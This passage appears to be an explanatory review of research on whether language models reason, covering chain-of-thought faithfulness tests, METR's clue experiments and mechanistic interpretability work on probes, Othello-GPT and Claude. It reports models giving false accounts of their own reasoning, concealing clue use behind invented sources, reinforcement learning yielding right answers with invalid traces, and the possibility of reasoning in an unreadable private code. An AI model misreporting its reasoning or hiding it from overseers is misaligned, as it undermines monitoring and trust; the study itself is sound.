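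Even models trained on correct traces produced invalid ones. On mazes harder than any in training, only about half of the successful paths followed a fully valid trace. This is a strict standard, since one bad step in thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, produced a more worrying result. Here it rewarded a correct path regardless of the trace. On the cave-like mazes, it raised accuracy from 56 to 89 per cent, while the share of successful paths with valid traces fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

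### Steps that make little difference

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of single steps in ordinary chains of thought. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, which shows whether the answer needs this step, and once with the earlier steps altered too, which shows whether this step can rescue the answer. The score is the average size of the two changes:

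score = ½(|*p*₁ − *p*₁′| + |*p*₂ − *p*₂′|)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the model's confidence with the original step, before and after the researchers alter the earlier steps, and *p*₁′ and *p*₂′ are the same measurements with the altered step. If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.88 with the original step and from 0.50 to 0.20 with the altered step, the score is 0.16.

On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30 per cent for the best model. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left one model's accuracy almost unchanged, but removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

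A check might be real even if it only confirms the answer and so doesn't change it. The second half of the score partly allows for this, because a real check should correct the answer when the earlier numbers are wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, the model wrote a correct check but still gave the wrong answer. But a low score could also mean that the model recognised an altered number as a mistake and ignored it, as a careful reasoner would.

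How much the steps matter also depends on the difficulty of the problem. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small Qwen3 models 50 times from each point in a chain of thought to see how often they reached the same answer. One step, which led the model to discover a sign error, raised this rate from about 52 to 94 per cent. Another step that read almost the same had no effect, and language models acting as judges were poor at telling such steps apart. Almost all responses to hard competition problems had at least one step that mattered, but fewer responses to easier problems did.

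Du and colleagues also found that switching on the smallest model's "thinking" mode mostly added responses in which the model was already likely, at the first step, to end up with the right answer. They overstate this result when they describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. Each restart let the model write the rest of its reasoning, so a model that reliably worked out the answer as it wrote would give the same result.

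### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval could explain this. On this view, the intermediate text fills the model's input with words that help it retrieve and combine solutions it has learned. He compares this to mumbling to jog your memory, where the words hardly matter, though related ones may help. This is close to the "jogging model" that Broome contrasted with real reasoning. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), his group argues against treating such text as thought.

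Kambhampati doubts that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before answering, because he thinks this is much harder for it than guessing the solution. But Merrill and Sabharwal's result suggests that for long serial problems, writing the steps is easier than guessing. A single pass can't reliably guess the final order of the cups, and writing the steps gives each pass an easier task. The steps don't have to describe separate reasoning, because the model can solve the problem by writing them.

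The hypothesis is hard to refute because Kambhampati places approximate retrieval somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning. Millière and Buckner describe a more definite version of this kind of scepticism, in which models succeed by interpolation on cases similar to their training examples but can't reliably extrapolate to cases unlike them. A tester could invent a set of rules at random, so that no solution was in the training text, ask for a much longer series of steps than the model had practised, and then change one intermediate result in the model's text. If the model is carrying out the rules, its later steps should follow from the changed number, whereas if the text only helps it retrieve an answer, a slightly wrong number should work about as well as the right one. Consistent success across many such systems of rules would leave little for the hypothesis to explain on those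 tasks.

The rotation puzzle is already a rough version of this test. The small transformers show that the architecture can apply a rule step by step, but they had trained on nothing else. Qwen3-32B, a general reasoning model from 2025, was given a prompt listing the result of every rotation from every orientation, so it only had to look them up in turn. It got 62 per cent right after four rotations and 29 per cent after eight. Kambhampati would expect this kind of failure, though small errors accumulating over the rotations could also cause it.

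Bubeck, who thinks the models reason as people do, takes the text much more literally. He invited Quanta Magazine to look at the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof, but only a summary of it is public. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models' original chains of thought private, so outsiders can't run most of these experiments on the strongest models. The researchers who spoke to Quanta agreed that negative results, especially from small open models, may not hold for the latest systems. Favourable results may not hold for them either.

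### When the model needs the text

The best evidence that chains of thought can be informative comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In August 2025, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* pointed out that the hints in earlier tests were very easy to use. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write about it.

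METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took work to decipher, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues the models couldn't use without writing out steps, METR found only three in which a model might have both hidden its steps and failed to mention the clue. Another language model, reading only the problem and the response, detected 99.3 per cent of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the others.

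METR's standard was looser than the one in the earlier tests. It counted a text as faithful if it showed the main steps of deciphering the clue, even if the model gave a false source for the numbers, such as a dream. Models often failed the stricter test of admitting that they had used a clue, even when the clue was difficult. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues. But for someone who wants to know how a model reached an answer, the steps are usually more useful than the admission. A model could in principle record its intermediate results in a private code that people can't read, but in these runs the models almost always used ordinary language.

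### What people say about their own reasoning

People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered.

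They also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it moving. Many then found the solution within a minute, but when he asked how they had thought of it, most didn't mention the moving cord. One, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees. He was probably wrong about where the idea came from, but he had worked out how to reach the second cord.

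The hint experiments on models have much the same design, so a model that doesn't mention a hint may still have reasoned. A convincing chain of thought isn't enough to show that a model reasoned, just as the shoppers' explanations weren't enough to show that they had compared the stockings.

The comparison is imperfect because the shoppers explained their choices after making them, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help to produce it. Such reasoning is more like long division on paper, where the written digits are part of how a pupil gets the result but don't show how she remembered that seven eights are 56. The explanation a model gives after answering is closer to the professor's account of the monkeys, as when a model wrongly claims to have added two numbers by the method children learn at school.

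## Can looking inside a model settle the question?

The researchers who found that a model misdescribed its own addition had traced the calculation inside the network. This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability. A mechanism is the organised internal parts and steps that produce a system's behaviour. Researchers usually look for a circuit, the part of a network responsible for its performance on one task. They can record and change every signal in the network, which nobody can do with a brain. But recording a billion numbers doesn't explain the behaviour until someone works out what the numbers do.

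### Probes, interventions and mistakes

Millière and Buckner explain the standard methods with an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject is "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". We might suspect that the network represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

We can start by training a probe, a small separate program that uses only the network's internal activity to predict whether a sentence's subject is plural. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates **w** · **x** + *b*, where **x** is the list of activity values at one layer of the network, and **w** and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples. A positive result means "plural". If the probe is usually right about new sentences, the activity contains information about whether the subject is plural, but the network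 may not use that information.

To find out whether a network uses the information it contains, we have to intervene. In 2022, Karim Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activity, and the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects.

Even then, we can't yet call the internal state mistaken. Flies trigger a certain neural state in frogs, and bees occasionally trigger it too. If the state stands for whatever triggers it, it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. We need a theory of what the state is for before we can say that the frog mistook a bee for a fly. Many philosophers base that theory on the state's history, since natural selection presumably kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies. Training could similarly determine what a network's internal state is for.

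With such a theory, we can investigate particular errors. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. We check whether the probe also reads "plural". If it does, we change that information to "singular" and leave everything else alone. If the model now writes a singular verb, it had probably misrepresented the subject as plural.

The theory is harder to supply for states that are supposed to be about the world. Training a model to predict text clearly rewards it for tracking subjects and verbs, but less clearly for tracking facts. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later training on people's rankings can reward tracking facts, because people prefer true answers.

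### When a network implements an algorithm

A probe finds a single piece of information, not the series of steps that makes up an algorithm. A network implements an algorithm if its internal states correspond to the algorithm's states and lead from one to the next in the same way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) express this as a consistency requirement in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Running part of the network's computation and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms should give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm's next step. The correspondence should also hold when researchers intervene on the network, in which case they call it a causal abstraction.

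Suppose we think that a network adds 1, 2 and 4 by adding the first two numbers to get a running total of 3, then adding 4, and that we know which units hold the running total. To test this, we run the network on 5, 3 and 6 and copy the values of those units into the run on 1, 2 and 4. If we are right, the running total becomes 8 and the network should answer 12, which isn't the answer to either of the original sums. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they score a proposed algorithm by how often the network's answer after a swap matches the algorithm's. The label "running total" can therefore be tested, unlike the wishful names that McDermott complained about.

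### Tracking variables in a program

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) used such swaps to study a small transformer trained on short programs. In a simplified example, the program contains the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", and the model has to give the value of w. The real programs had 17 lines, many of them irrelevant, with up to four steps between the question and the answer.

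At first the network learned only that the answer was a number, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Then it started answering with the number from the program's first line, or sometimes the second. This raised its accuracy to 56 per cent, because long chains tended to begin on those lines. Much later it learned to follow the chains, and got more than 99.9 per cent of new programs right.

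To see how, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain, recorded the network's activity, and copied parts of it into the original run. When the network couldn't use its shortcut, the number generally moved from one line of the chain to the next in successive layers. One attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, helped with both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reused a procedure. The researchers also found separate parts of the activity for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only these parts had the predicted effect 92 per cent of the time for numbers and 87 per cent for names.

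Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of non-content-specific computation, because the procedure works the same way for any letters and numbers. (Millière worked on both papers.) But the network also kept its old shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it mostly still took the number straight from there, so it could reach two correct answers by different means. Wu and colleagues could trace the number only partway along the longest chains, so their account of those is incomplete. The network was trained only on this task, so the result is evidence of what transformers can learn, but not of what a chatbot has learned.

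### Syllogisms and world knowledge

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a similar procedure in GPT-2 Medium, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and counted its answer as correct if it gave C a higher probability than B.

In the circuit they found, early layers wrongly favour B, because B followed "all A are" in the first premise. Another part of the network then detects B in both premises and lowers its score, and later attention heads promote C. When the researchers disabled these heads, performance fell, and when they disabled all the others, it recovered fully. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters. Kim and colleagues nevertheless distinguish it from the way an expert applies rules of logic. Avoiding the repeated term gives the right answer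 here but isn't a rule of inference.

With real words, the model still needed the circuit. The circuit alone was enough for arguments with true premises, but not for ones like "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond." Changing the first word of such an argument shouldn't affect the answer. When the terms were letters, the change made almost no difference on average, but with real words it weakened the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers suspect that other attention heads were bringing in what the model had learned about the world.

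People's beliefs interfere with their logic too, so this doesn't show that the model has no general procedure. The circuit's limited range is a better reason for doubt. Of the 15 valid forms of syllogism tested, GPT-2 Medium got only four right more than 60 per cent of the time, including the form above, at 67 per cent. It got seven others right less than a quarter of the time. Llama 3.2, a newer model with a billion parameters and a similar circuit, was always right when the terms were letters but only 70 per cent of the time when the premises were false.

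### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and these then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue such lists with legal moves, without ever showing it a board or the rules. They also left out of its training every game that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, and it still made legal moves in those games.

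Li and colleagues could read the board from the network's activity only with a nonlinear probe. This left some doubt, because a powerful probe might compute part of the board itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues largely removed that doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Linear probes had failed when trained to identify discs as black or white, but worked very well when trained to identify them as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Both teams also edited the network's internal representation of the board, and the network then chose moves that were legal on the edited board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and found similar representations in all of them.

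Later researchers asked how the network works out the state of the board. In 2024 a group traced one unit that becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as the other player's, which is sometimes wrong and has to be corrected by later layers. The unit doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The group's best guess was that the network combines many such rules, a "bag of heuristics", although they couldn't rule out that it also uses a neater algorithm.

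These rules don't refute the earlier finding. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which also studies them, still describes the network as updating its internal board, then using it to choose a move. But the rules make the network look less like a person who understands how discs get trapped and can apply that idea to any square.

Whether Othello-GPT has a "world model" therefore depends on how much the term requires. Millière and Buckner think it meets a minimal definition, which requires that a system's internal states mirror the structure of something and that the system's success depend on this mirroring. If a world model must also follow one consistent set of rules, Othello-GPT seems to fall short. If the system must simulate possible future moves before choosing one, there is no evidence that Othello-GPT does this.

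### Recall and addition in Claude

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built a simplified stand-in for the network with parts that were easier to interpret, traced computations through it, and checked the results by intervening in the original model.

When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity representing Texas before the model answered Austin. When they replaced that activity with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model was at least partly taking two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It also linked Dallas directly to Austin, possibly because the two names often occur together in text.

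*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that Claude also used several routes at once to add 36 and 59. One route gave an estimate of around 92, while others gave the total's ending as 5, or as 95. Together these produced 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, an explanation it had presumably learned from people's descriptions of addition. This account was false, but by Levesque's standard the method would probably still count as addition, provided it worked for numbers in general.

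Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tracing gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their questions were also short, and the model they studied dates from 2024. Brauer and colleagues looked inside a larger model, DeepSeek V3, in their filler experiments, but outsiders can't do the same with the strongest commercial models because the companies don't release the networks.

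### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use results like these to argue that language models can understand things. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each more demanding than the last, and treat all three as ways of seeing connections.

Conceptual understanding involves connecting different appearances of the same thing. Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in photographs. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was mentioned or shown. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. The pattern clearly affected what the model said, although researchers still disagree about how reliably their tools identify such patterns.

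State-of-the-world understanding means connecting things as they are actually connected. A model can store a link between Marie Curie and physics or, like Othello-GPT, update its record as the situation changes.

Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Beckmann and Queloz's example is a network trained on clock arithmetic with 113 numbers. It soon memorised its training examples but kept failing on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it suddenly began to get the new ones right. Researchers disabled different parts of the network and found that a general circuit had been growing gradually. The sudden improvement came when training, which penalised large connection strengths, removed the memorised answers. This should be a good example of understanding for Wilkenfeld, who thinks of understanding as compression, because a short procedure replaced a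 long list of answers.

This scheme is a model-based account of understanding, and Dr Decode, who looked for the formula inside the falling-objects program, would welcome it. It won't persuade anyone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience. Beckmann and Queloz accept that having a circuit fixed by training isn't the same as being able to discover a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem.

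Their main reservation is that a model can have all three kinds of understanding and still not rely on them. They call language models a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one mechanism makes sports in general more likely, including football, while another links Jordan to basketball. When Jack Merullo and colleagues removed parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs, it recited much less of its training text but kept most of its ability at logical problems. So memory and more general skills are partly separate in the network, but a correct answer doesn't show which produced it.

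Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we can't trust such a system as we would trust a person who has grasped a few principles. People also use shortcuts, they say, but can override them and look for simpler explanations. This may give people too much credit, but it is fair to say that training does little to make a network give up a shortcut that works, and Wu's network kept its shortcut.

### Probes for truth

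Several researchers have looked for a state inside language models that marks a statement as true, because this might be part of having a belief. They trained probes on true and false statements, and the probes did well. But when Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", some did worse than chance. Millière and Buckner explain that a probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found in Wikipedia.

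In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) describe later work that deals with much of this problem. One group proposed that models represent truth in two ways. For example, a model might have one number that is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a second that is the same for positive statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones. The two numbers would be identical on positive statements, so a probe trained only on those could rely on either. If it relied on the second, it would get every negated statement wrong. Training on both kinds of statement would fix this.

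Even with the repair, a probe could learn "widely believed by experts" while researchers thought it had learned "true", because the two fit nearly the same statements. Researchers would need to test it on statements where the two differ. Othello is a much easier case because they can compare the probe's output with the correct board, and each square has only three possible states.

### Several explanations for one network

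John Anderson thought psychologists would need physiological evidence to decide between rival theories of mental images. Méloux and colleagues tested whether complete access to a network is enough to decide such questions.

Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check separately for each of the two cases in which exactly one is true. In a network with two hidden layers of three units each, the researchers tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed every interchange intervention. Each algorithm also fitted several different groups of units. The researchers also started from the network instead of a candidate algorithm, looking for parts that could do the whole task alone.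 They found many, and could interpret a single part in more than one way.

XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Longer and more varied tasks should rule out more candidate explanations, but a larger network also has far more places to find a match. Researchers don't usually search this thoroughly, so they may stop at the first explanation that fits. The dispute over the clock and pizza networks suggests that the problem isn't confined to tiny examples.

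Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not always need a unique explanation. If engineers can use either of two accounts of a diagnostic system to predict what it will do with new patients and to correct it, a hospital could use either account. This is less helpful to a philosopher who says that a model reasons only if it follows one particular rule. If a different rule fits the network equally well, the philosopher needs a further reason to say that the network follows the first.

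### Why internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that we can't interpret internal states as beliefs, desires or intentions without watching how the system behaves in many settings. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief, which should depend mainly on the evidence, and acceptance, which varies with what is at stake. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, without believing it. In her office, the two states would look much the same, since either would hold the content "my client is innocent" and guide what she does. To tell which state she is in, we would have to see whether she relies on the client's innocence elsewhere, for example by leaving the client alone with her savings.

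A probe that finds "innocent" in a language model can't make this distinction. Friedman and Duede recommend varying the model's instructions, the earlier conversation, the tools it can use and the purpose of the request. They still see value in internal studies, but think behaviour should guide them. They compare this to research on fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Scientists had been stimulating the fish with broad signals until they watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produces narrow ones. When they used narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

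This argument is convincing about belief, but it doesn't show that probes are the wrong tool, because researchers could run the same probe in every one of those settings. It is weaker for a narrower question, such as whether a network follows chains of variables by one procedure. Even there, Wu and colleagues could isolate the procedure only by choosing programs on which the shortcut gave the wrong answer, which they identified by studying the network's behaviour. Judging a system by its behaviour can also require looking inside it. Block's machine would respond sensibly in every conversational setting anyone tried, and we would have to open it to find the stored replies.

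### Which definitions the evidence meets

None of these findings shows that a model meets Boghossian's Taking Condition. Wu's network passes a number along a chain, but nothing in the results suggests that it takes one line to support another. In Shea's version, taking is a feeling that a step is right, which may have a rough counterpart in models. Beckmann and Queloz mention internal signals of a model's confidence in its answers. But they regard these as scattered checks, and confidence in an answer isn't the same as a sense that it follows from something.

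The evidence that a model reasons is strongest under accounts that require only a general procedure. The variable-tracking network meets Shea's standard for computation that isn't content-specific, at least where it can't use its shortcut. It also seems to meet Buckner's lower bound for inference, which requires generalisable procedures that respond to structure. Nwadike and colleagues require a multi-step procedure that changes with the problem's difficulty, and the network used more layers for longer chains. It is less clear whether following a chain counts as the "search" they have in mind.

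Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also require states with a language-like format and a logical rule. Millière and Buckner leave open whether the network's states have that format and whether its procedure is as robust as a built-in logical rule. The syllogism circuit isn't a better candidate because the rule has to be a logical one, though interference from world knowledge wouldn't disqualify it on this account.

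Lawrence and Maasch asked whether a network's parameters can store rules and how anyone could find them. The variable-tracking study partly answers both questions. But Lawrence and Maasch's definition requires a rule to apply exactly, and swaps that work 92 per cent of the time don't prove that the network has such a rule. A proof might be possible for a network that small, but it would tell us little about a model with a trillion parameters.

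The tasks in all these studies are also short. To decide whether Bubeck or Kambhampati is right about the unit distance proof, someone would have to trace how the model chose its arguments and joined them over a very long chain of thought. Finding the circuit that names one capital city or computes one sum would be a very small part of that work. Only OpenAI has both the network and the original text of the chain of thought.
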